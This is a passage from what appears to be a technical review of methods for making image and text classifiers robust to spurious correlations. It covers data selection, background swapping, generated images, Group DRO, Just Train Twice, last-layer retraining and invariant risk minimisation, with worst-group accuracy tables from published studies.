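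The score for standard training on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% and 73.2% that other laboratories reported, probably in large part because Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 17.2 for reweighting groups and 10.4 for subsampling groups. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A model builder who can collect only a few hundred group labels should therefore probably use them for the validation set.

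The results also support the explanation of why the effect of reweighting fades. When the comparison was limited to models with weak penalties on large weights and no early stopping, reweighting groups lost 12 points and subsampling groups lost 1.5. The best reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped after three passes through the data. If each pass draws 4,795 images, training drew each waterbird on land about 64 times but never drew about 36% of the landbirds on land, so reweighting that stops this early is close to subsampling.

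They recommend trying subsampling first, because it trains faster and depends less on the settings. But it is a poor choice for MultiNLI, where a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss reached 78.0%, 8.4 points above the best balancing method. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the sentence pairs to break the link between negation words and the label, although only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word. Losing so much data probably cancels the benefit.

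### Choosing which examples to keep

Builders also discard data to save computing time. They keep a *coreset*, a small part of the training data chosen in the hope that a model will learn nearly as much from it as from the whole. They usually score each example by difficulty and keep the hardest, the easiest or a mixture. This needs no group labels, but it can change the balance of the groups without anyone noticing.

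The easiest examples for a trained model are mostly those in which the background agrees with the label, so keeping only those removes most of the minority examples. Average accuracy may hardly change, because the minority groups contribute little to it. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five difficulty scores and several selection rules on ten datasets. These are some of its worst-group accuracies after keeping 40% of the data, with the classes as equal as possible and difficulty measured as the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the correct label.

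| Examples kept | Waterbirds | UrbanCars (both cues) | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 16.8% | 58.9% | 77.4% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 83.3% | 50.4% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 23.2% | 38.3% | 63.0% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 7.2% | 79.0% | 43.2% |

Keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars because many of the hardest examples there belong to minority groups. On CelebA the order reversed, and on CivilComments choosing examples at random beat all three alternatives. A rule that works on one dataset is therefore not safe to use on another without checking worst-group accuracy.

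Scores that use a pretrained network's features to measure how far an image is from typical images changed the balance of the groups less. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that one such score produced coresets about as biased as randomly chosen ones on Waterbirds and on a version of UrbanCars in which the accompanying object is the cue. Such scores are therefore less likely to worsen the correlation by accident, but also less useful for reducing it.

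Keeping the hardest examples still gave the most balanced groups in very small coresets, but it stopped improving worst-group accuracy when the coreset was below about 10% of the data on Waterbirds, or about 40% on CivilComments. The very hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual images, which are a poor basis for learning what a waterbird looks like. To confirm that difficulty matters separately from balance, the researchers fixed the number of images from each group. Choosing the hardest images within each group then did no better than choosing at random, and often did worse. Leaving out the hardest 3% of all images helped in some of the smallest coresets.

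### Selecting for rare concepts

A newer method selects images by what they contain instead of by how hard they are. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use a pretrained vision network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's features into thousands of recurring visual patterns, or "concepts". A concept might be a beak, a branch or a hand holding a bird. The method has four steps:

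1. Measure how strongly each concept appears in each image.
2. Add up each concept's strength over the images selected so far, and score the selection by the sum of ln(1 + total) over all concepts.
3. Repeatedly add the image that raises this score most. Raising a concept's total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the score, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01, so the method favours concepts that are still rare in the selection.
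4. Give an image extra credit when similar images contain the same concepts, so that isolated oddities do not crowd out useful rare cases.

Selecting images this way does not require group labels. The table compares 10% subsets of Waterbirds, about 480 images each. The last column gives the share of test birds that the model classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

| Selection | Minority images | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
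|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, with the method's group counts | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Hardest, with the method's group counts | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Concept-based method | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

For the control in the second row, Zhang and colleagues chose images at random but took as many from each group as their method had. Matching the group sizes in this way raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, which is 70% of the method's improvement over random selection. The concepts therefore account for at most about five percentage points of that improvement, and for very little of the improved resistance to background changes.

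The method makes a small training set less harmful, but it does not repair the full one. None of its subsets of Waterbirds did better than training on the whole dataset, which gave 80.1%. The method also needs some minority images to select from. Selecting for rarity alone did worse than selecting at random on a set of North American bird photographs. Keeping the images with the rarest concepts gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for a random choice and 42.9% for the full method.

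### Swapping backgrounds in the training data

Swapping backgrounds can repair the training data as well as test a model. If the training program keeps pasting birds onto different backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label. Swapping can also supply images of waterbirds on land when no such photographs exist. The main drawback is having to separate each bird from its original background.

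Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced that cost with a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. A person takes a small sample of training images, divides each into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and marks the patches that contain part of the bird. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in just over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these grids to find the bird in every other training image.
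3. The program uses one cut-off to extract the bird with as little background as possible, and another to extract the background with no trace of the bird.
4. An image-filling network completes the hole in each background.
5. During training, the program randomly resizes, rotates and shifts a bird and pastes it onto a random background. It takes half the backgrounds from landbird images and half from waterbird images, so it needs no background labels.

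One set of models was trained on all of Waterbirds and another on a version without the two minority groups. In the table, last-layer retraining means keeping the trained network's features and refitting only its final linear layer on balanced data. The mask-based method is an earlier way to alter foregrounds and backgrounds during training.

| Method | Extra information | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, majority groups only |
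|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Mask-based method | an exact mask for every training image | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 287 coarse masks | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Removing the minority groups lowered AutoBackSwap's score by less than one point. Last-layer retraining did worse than standard training, because it cannot balance the groups without minority images. Stronger general-purpose augmentation, which blends images and changes their colours, also failed, scoring 15.9% in the last column. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthened the model's reliance on the background.

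These results may overstate how well the method would work on ordinary photographs. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto scenes, so the repair repeats the process that created the test images. The other two datasets, one of dogs and one of vehicles, contain only computer-generated pictures. Gains on the dog pictures varied widely. AutoBackSwap scored 88.9% against 89.1% for standard training in the easiest setting, and 64.3% against 51.3% in one of the hardest. Tuning the settings also involved measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the procedure still relied partly on group labels.

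Missing part of the object lowers worst-group accuracy more than including some background. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by deriving the grids from the exact bird outlines that come with Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group fell sharply when the grids marked only the patches that a bird filled completely, but only slightly when they marked every patch with even one pixel of bird. A grid of 8 × 8 patches was too coarse. The quality of the filling mattered less, since replacing the hole with the background's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

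The method does not remove cues that are part of the object, such as a tag on an animal or the blur of a particular camera. The program also pastes each bird without checking whether it could plausibly stand in that spot. Because the method removes the background's predictive value, it is a bad choice where the background is legitimate evidence for the task.

### Generating new images

A generative model can create whole new images instead of recombining parts of old ones. In SAGE, Luo and colleagues try to do this without knowing what the spurious feature is:

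1. Convert the training images of each class into features with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and cluster similar images. On Waterbirds, images in the same cluster usually share a background.
2. Give each cluster its own new word, and train the image generator Stable Diffusion further on prompts that combine the class name with that word.
3. Merge words that have come to mean nearly the same thing.
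4. Generate as many images as there are in the original training set, with more from the rarer clusters.
5. Train the classifier on the original and generated images together.
6. Generate a small set with equal numbers from each merged cluster, and refit the classifier's last layer on it.

Tests of the separate parts show where the improvement comes from:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
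|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated images of each class, not aimed at rare clusters | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With generated images from steps 1 to 4 | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original training images, last layer refitted on the best generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly all the improvement comes from refitting the last layer on balanced generated images. Adding generated images to the main training set helps much less. It gained 4.3 points on Waterbirds, but in a single run, and standard training varied by 4.2 points between runs. Ordinary generated images lowered accuracy on Waterbirds, presumably because the generator also tends to put waterbirds on water.

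MetaShift is the only one of the three datasets with no minority groups in training. All its training cats are with beds or sofas and all its training dogs are with benches or bikes, while every test animal is with a shelf. SAGE raised worst-group accuracy by about 15 points to 79.1%, but the smaller test group has only 201 images, so that figure is uncertain by nearly six points either way. The shelf also favours neither class, unlike the backgrounds in a reversed test, where a forest behind a gull suggests the wrong class.

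If the training data had no waterbirds on land, SAGE would have no cluster of them to enlarge, because it clusters each class separately. AutoBackSwap could still make that combination by placing a waterbird against a forest taken from a landbird photograph. SAGE's clustering can work with only a few examples. On Waterbirds, two of the clusters that appear to hold minority combinations had only 25 images each. But a rare cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting, and generating more images like those would not help with the background.

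The number of images per cluster in the balanced set is also hard to choose. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% with 8, 12 and 16 images per cluster word, and someone without group labels would have no direct way to tell which number was best. A generator may also draw the wrong kind of bird when the prompt asks for a rare combination, which would add label errors to the group most easily harmed by them. Someone who knows the birds should therefore check a sample of the generated images before training on them.

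## Changing how the model is trained

Changing the training procedure can produce a better model from the same data. The methods differ mainly in the group labels they need. Some need a label for every training example, some need a few hundred labelled examples, and one needs only a record of where each example came from. Most of the scores below date from 2019 to 2022 and come from ResNet-50 or, for text, from BERT, a language network of the same period. They are good evidence of how the methods work but a poor guide to a current network's scores.

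### Group DRO

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss:

worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

An earlier algorithm updated the model at each step on whichever group had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this was unstable in some settings. Their version gives every group a weight, q₁ to q₄, and repeats three steps:

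1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × the group's loss).
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄.

Suppose the four weights start out equal, at 0.25, and the step size is 1.

| Group | Loss | e^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.25 |
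| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.45 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |

Waterbirds on land now have nearly half the total weight, although they make up 1.2% of the training images. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would raise their weight to 0.66. If their loss fell below that of every other group, their weight would shrink again. In practice the step size is much smaller, often 0.01, so a shift as large as the one in the table takes about a hundred rounds. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time.

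Reweighting, by contrast, sets the weights from the group sizes before training, but the smallest group is not always the hardest. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues think the fixed weights gave the rare group too much weight. Group DRO's lead over fixed weights was smaller on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%).

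For neural networks, there may be no better fixed weights for the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Like reweighting, Group DRO can lose its effect in a network large enough to memorise the minority examples. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so there is nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with *regularisation*, which here means either a strong penalty on large weights or stopping early. These are their worst-group test accuracies:

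| Dataset | Settings | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Default | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

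The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA. A penalty this strong kept the network from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, standard training reached only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group, while Group DRO reached 97.5%. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Sagawa and colleagues' figures show that Group DRO under the default settings brought a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, almost no gain on MultiNLI and none on CelebA, although they say it brought no improvement. Regularisation still added as many as nine points more.

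Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. A term k/√n was therefore added to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and k is a tunable constant. With k = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the small group after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With k = 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

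Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it can't protect a group with no training examples, because it has no loss to measure for that group.

### Penalising the spurious direction

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final linear layer multiplies them by weights to produce the answer. Group DRO affects the features only through the loss. A newer method, SCER, also acts on them directly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, define two directions among the features:

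- The *spurious direction* is the difference between the average features of one class on different backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, averaged over the classes.
- The *core direction* is the difference between the average features of different classes on the same background, averaged over the backgrounds.

SCER adds two terms to the Group DRO loss. One penalises final-layer weights that line up with the spurious direction, and the other rewards weights that line up with the core direction. Both terms also grow with the distance between the averages, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the average features of waterbirds on land and on water closer together.

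Park and colleagues support this with a theorem for a simplified case, in which the training data contain only the majority groups and the features have a normal distribution with the same spread in every group. When the minority groups do worst, which is the usual case,

worst-group error = Φ((spurious term − core term) / 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the spurious term is 1 and the core term is 3, the error is Φ(−1), or 16%. Reducing the spurious term to zero lowers it to 6.7%. The theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works, partly because the proof uses signed differences between the averages while the definitions used for training take absolute values.

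On Waterbirds, SCER reached 91.2%, against 78.6% for Group DRO in the same comparison. But Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO in 2019, so that gap is not evidence that SCER is better than well-tuned Group DRO.

The results on ColorMNIST are more informative. This dataset contains handwritten digits in two classes, with colour as the spurious feature. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognised every digit perfectly would score about 75%.

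| ColorMNIST training data | Standard training | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and label 95% correlated | 10.1% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Colour and label 99% correlated | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One of the four groups missing | 9.7% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

SCER's lead is small at 95% but large when minority examples are very rare or one group is missing. In the missing-group test, one class still appeared in both colours, so the program could estimate the spurious direction from that class. It could not do so if both minority groups were missing. If every waterbird were over water and every landbird over land, for example, neither class would appear on both backgrounds, so the program could not calculate the difference between backgrounds within a class.

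### Just Train Twice

Labelling the background of every training image can cost more than the builder can afford. *Just Train Twice* uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. A model trained briefly in the standard way usually relies on the background, so the training images it gets wrong include many in which the background is misleading. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use four steps:

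1. Train a model in the standard way and stop before it fits all the training data.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Copy each of these examples several times into the training set.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the list, which therefore had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply that roughly 70 of the others were landbirds on water and 135 were waterbirds on water. More than half of the list was therefore waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the training set and a briefly trained model often predicts "landbird".

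Those majority images were useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, presumably because copying them had helped to balance the classes. Replacing every image on the list with a random image from the same group changed the result by less than a point, so the number of images from each group mattered much more than which images they were.

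| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Share of the lowest-scoring group in the training data | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of that group in the list of errors | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |

Averaged over the four datasets, the method achieved 75% of Group DRO's improvement over standard training. On MultiNLI it achieved only about half. Many of the first model's mistakes there had little to do with negation words, so the worst group made up only a slightly larger share of the list than of the training data. On CivilComments, balancing the labels alone worked about as well as Group DRO, so the gain there may have little to do with finding the right group.

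The method also depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, it worked well with 40 to 60 passes through the data, and less well with fewer or more. A model that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, so the list of its errors becomes nearly empty. Mislabelled images are also likely to end up on the list, and copying them would magnify the labelling errors, as balancing can.

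On Waterbirds, updating the list every 10 passes as the second model improved gave 77.1%, compared with 86.7% for a fixed list. A related method, which continually trains on the examples with the highest current loss, reached 75.9%. At some points in training, these high-loss examples included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 group-labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%, but halving the set lowered accuracy to 76.0%.

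### Last-layer retraining

A small labelled set can do more than help choose settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used it to refit the final layer of a network that had already learned to rely on the background:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer and keep everything before it.
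3. From a held-out set with group labels, take all the images in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Run these images through the network and record the features. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image.
5. Fit a new linear classifier (a logistic regression) to these features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random selections, and average the weights.

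| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Worst group, after retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Average, standard training | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
| Average, after retraining | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group scores are close to those of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, because the averages are weighted by the group proportions of the training data, where the background is a helpful cue.

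The penalty in step 5 is important on Waterbirds because the balanced set has only about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. Retraining more of the network on so few images also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 90.7% when the last block of layers was retrained and 35.6% when the whole network was retrained from scratch.

The images in the balanced set should also be new to the network. On CelebA, reusing training images for the refit gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for held-out images. The network had probably memorised some of the blond men, so their features were a poor guide to blond men it had not seen. A further test supports this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only for the refit, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

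### The core feature is often there already

Last-layer retraining can work only if the network has learned features that describe the bird as well as the background. To test whether it learns them, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then evaluated it on the test birds against plain grey.

| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst class, birds on grey |
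|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land and misclassified most of its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-weight model likewise adds a contribution from shape to one from the background. Last-layer retraining keeps both features and fits new weights for them on data in which the background does not help predict the class.

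Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. So the network relied on the spurious part of the image, whether that was the background or the bird.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether Group DRO learns better features than standard training or only weights them better. They trained networks both ways and refitted the last layer of each on balanced data. On Waterbirds, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, while accuracy for Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no group method they tried beat standard training by more than one or two points after both were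 refitted. The refit did not improve the best Group DRO models, except on satellite images, where it helped the model adapt to newer photographs. Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the last layer.

Strong penalties on large weights had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. This suggests that the strong regularisation Group DRO requires helps more by improving the last layer than by improving the features.

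The Waterbirds evidence is limited, though, because all these networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. A refitted ResNet-50 scored about 88% with no other training on Waterbirds, so the results don't show how much a network learned from standard training and how much from ImageNet. CelebA gives better evidence. A network trained only on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, which rose to 85.0% after the refit. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 73.1% after a refit. The first network had evidently learned a good deal about hair colour from standard training on the skewed portraits.

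### When retraining the last layer is not enough

As the comparison with AutoBackSwap showed, last-layer retraining fails without minority examples for the refit, although the first stage doesn't need them. Composite images may serve as substitutes. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and the network became more accurate on new backgrounds while losing little accuracy on unedited photographs.

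The refit also fails if the network never learned the core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that this can happen in a two-layer network, which quickly learns the spurious feature under standard training while its weights for the core feature barely change. The paper proposes starting with balanced data and adding the rest gradually, so that the network learns the core feature first.

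For a network trained on Waterbirds without pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The network had apparently not learned to recognise the birds from fewer than 5,000 training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex picture that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a refit recovered the complex feature almost as well as training on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, the refit failed for cars and trucks but seemed to work for clothing and for a second digit.

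A control makes part of that success less convincing. They trained another network on the simple digits alone and refitted its last layer on the full images. It scored 92.1% on clothing, about as well as the network trained on images with clothing from the start, so general features learned from digits were enough. The control was clearly worse only on the second digit, at 92% against 99%. A high score after a refit therefore does not prove that the network learned the core feature during standard training.

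A network may have some useful features but not enough of them. When shape and texture conflict, a network trained on ImageNet classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. On satellite photographs of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, the best refitted network that Izmailov and colleagues tested was right only 50.6% of the time in the region where it did worst.

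### Invariance across environments

Sometimes the only extra label is the source of each example, such as a camera or a hospital. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats each source as a separate *environment*. It assumes that the core feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment, while the strength of a spurious correlation varies.

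Suppose the background agrees with the label 95% of the time at one camera and 80% at another. Under the logistic loss, the best weight for a feature of size 1 that agrees with the label with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For the background this is 2.94 at the first camera and 1.39 at the second, so no single weight is best at both. If the bird's visible shape agrees with the label 90% of the time at both cameras, its best weight is 2.20 at both. IRM looks for features on which one final classifier has the lowest possible loss in every environment. Among these, it chooses the features and classifier with the smallest total loss, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains.

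That condition is hard to impose exactly, so in practice builders add a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the usual form, which minimises the sum over environments of

loss + α × (slope)².

The slope is the rate at which an environment's loss changes when all the model's scores are multiplied by a number close to 1. If scaling every score slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty is positive.

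A model can avoid the penalty by giving every image a score of zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it unchanged and the slope is therefore zero. Its logistic loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, the same as for giving each of two classes a probability of one half. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), the usual way of training IRM ended at 0.69 on all three classification tasks, while an ideal reference model had test losses of 0.47, 0.58 and 0.24. A different way of enforcing the same condition gave 0.51, 0.69 and 0.47, so part of the problem lay in how the model was optimised. A network that memorises its training data also avoids the penalty, because the slope approaches zero along with the loss.

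A low penalty on the training data is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can have a near-zero penalty and match the ideal invariant model on almost all the training data, yet behave like a standard model on data far from the training set.

The environments must also differ in how often the background agrees with the label. If it agreed 95% of the time at both cameras, its best weight would be 2.94 at both, and IRM would have no basis for rejecting it. A second camera on the same shore might therefore not help.

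Park and colleagues tested IRM, Group DRO and SCER on a version of ColorMNIST with two training environments. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, and label noise limits any model that uses only the digit to about 75%. IRM's average accuracy was 54.8%. Group DRO reached 68.2% and SCER 72.6%, using groups inferred from a first model's errors. Those two scores varied by five to seven points between runs, so they do not establish which method is better.

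*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a version of IRM that infers the environments from other information recorded with each example, which would help when nobody knows which sources differ.

### Choosing a method

Last-layer retraining is usually the best method to try first. It needs few labels, and once the program has computed the features, the refit takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images. If the result is poor, the builder can check how well the same features separate the classes when the spurious feature is absent. Poor separation suggests that the features are the problem, in which case a better pretrained network or more varied data will probably help more than another way of weighting the examples.

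| Group labels available | Minority examples available | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred held-out examples | Some in every group of the labelled set | One standard run and a short refit | Last-layer retraining |
| All training and validation examples | Some in every group | Several full runs to tune the regularisation | Subsampling first, then Group DRO with a strong penalty or early stopping |
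| All training and validation examples | Very few, or one group missing while the other class appears on both backgrounds | Several full runs | SCER, compared with Group DRO |
| About a hundred validation examples | Some in the training data, but unlabelled | Two full runs for each choice of settings | Just Train Twice |
| Only the source of each example | Unknown, but the correlation differs between sources | Several full runs | IRM as an experiment, compared with standard training |
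| None | Some, but unlabelled | One standard run and a short refit | Label a few hundred held-out examples, then retrain the last layer |
| Any | None in either minority group | Depends on how the new examples are made | Collect examples or make composites before changing the training |

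## Checking that a repair holds up, and whether pretrained models still need one

Researchers who propose a repair usually choose the datasets for its first test and tune the competing methods themselves. Independent comparisons remove some of that advantage, and several repairs look weaker in them.

### Many methods under the same conditions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, online text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the one that did best on validation data, and retrained the model with those settings using three random seeds.

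They distinguish four reasons a model may do badly on a group. The last column of the table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy when they kept the features from standard training and trained only the final classifier on balanced samples.

| Problem | Example with birds | Change from balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds are mostly over water, landbirds mostly over land | +8.1 points |
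| Class imbalance | There are few waterbirds | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | There are few night photographs of either kind of bird | 0.0 points |
| Missing attribute | Nobody photographed any bird in snow | −0.4 points |

The last row covers the case where a subpopulation has no training examples, and none of the balancing strategies did better than standard training there. The Waterbirds training set has some birds in every group, so a repair that works on it may still fail on a group missing from the training data. For attribute imbalance, balancing the data while the network learned its features gained 1.1 points, so the features from standard training are not always good enough.

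Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes and four groups, and networks learn their spurious features early in training. To see how repairs cope with harder data, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models and built two new datasets. SpuCoAnimals contains ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, with 20 images on the usual background for each one on another. In SpuCoSun the scene is the label, and a computer-generated object, such as a golf ball or a watermelon, is the spurious feature. These are some of the worst-group accuracies, with every method tuned on group-labelled validation images:

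| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | CelebA (4) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The repairs helped on all five datasets but left a larger gap on those with more groups. Averaged over the methods, worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points below average accuracy with four groups, nearly 10 points below with eight and 18 points below with 16. Joshi and colleagues say this is mainly because settings that suit every group are hard to find, though they acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways. Chance also widens the measured gap. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if a model's true accuracy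 were 75% in all 16 groups, its lowest measured score would typically be about five points below that.

A spurious feature that networks learn slowly can make Just Train Twice less effective. In one version of SpuCoSun, each class appears with one kind of object, such as golf balls in recreational scenes. In the other, each class appears with three kinds, which take longer to learn. Standard training scored lower with one kind than with three (21.9% against 29.3%), but Just Train Twice scored higher (63.5% against 55.8%). A network that learns the cue slowly uses some of the core feature from the start, so the early mistakes that Just Train Twice relies on are a less accurate guide to the groups. Last-layer retraining, which uses real group labels, scored about the same on both versions.

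Balancing the groups beat Group DRO on four of the five datasets, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Joshi and colleagues claim that balancing did better on all five, but their CelebA scores are 88.6% for balancing and 89.4% for Group DRO. The result still supports trying the simpler method first.

### When minority examples are very scarce

Delzer and Bender tested repairs with much less data. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with 8 in each minority group, and they trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch. They compared two methods from research on robust training, last-layer retraining and Group DRO, with three from research on explaining models' decisions.

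One of those three, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each training picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the altered picture still shows the original class. If it does, the change affected only a cue, and CFKD adds the picture to the training set with its original label. This creates the missing combinations of class and cue, so CFKD can work even when the training set has no examples from the minority groups.

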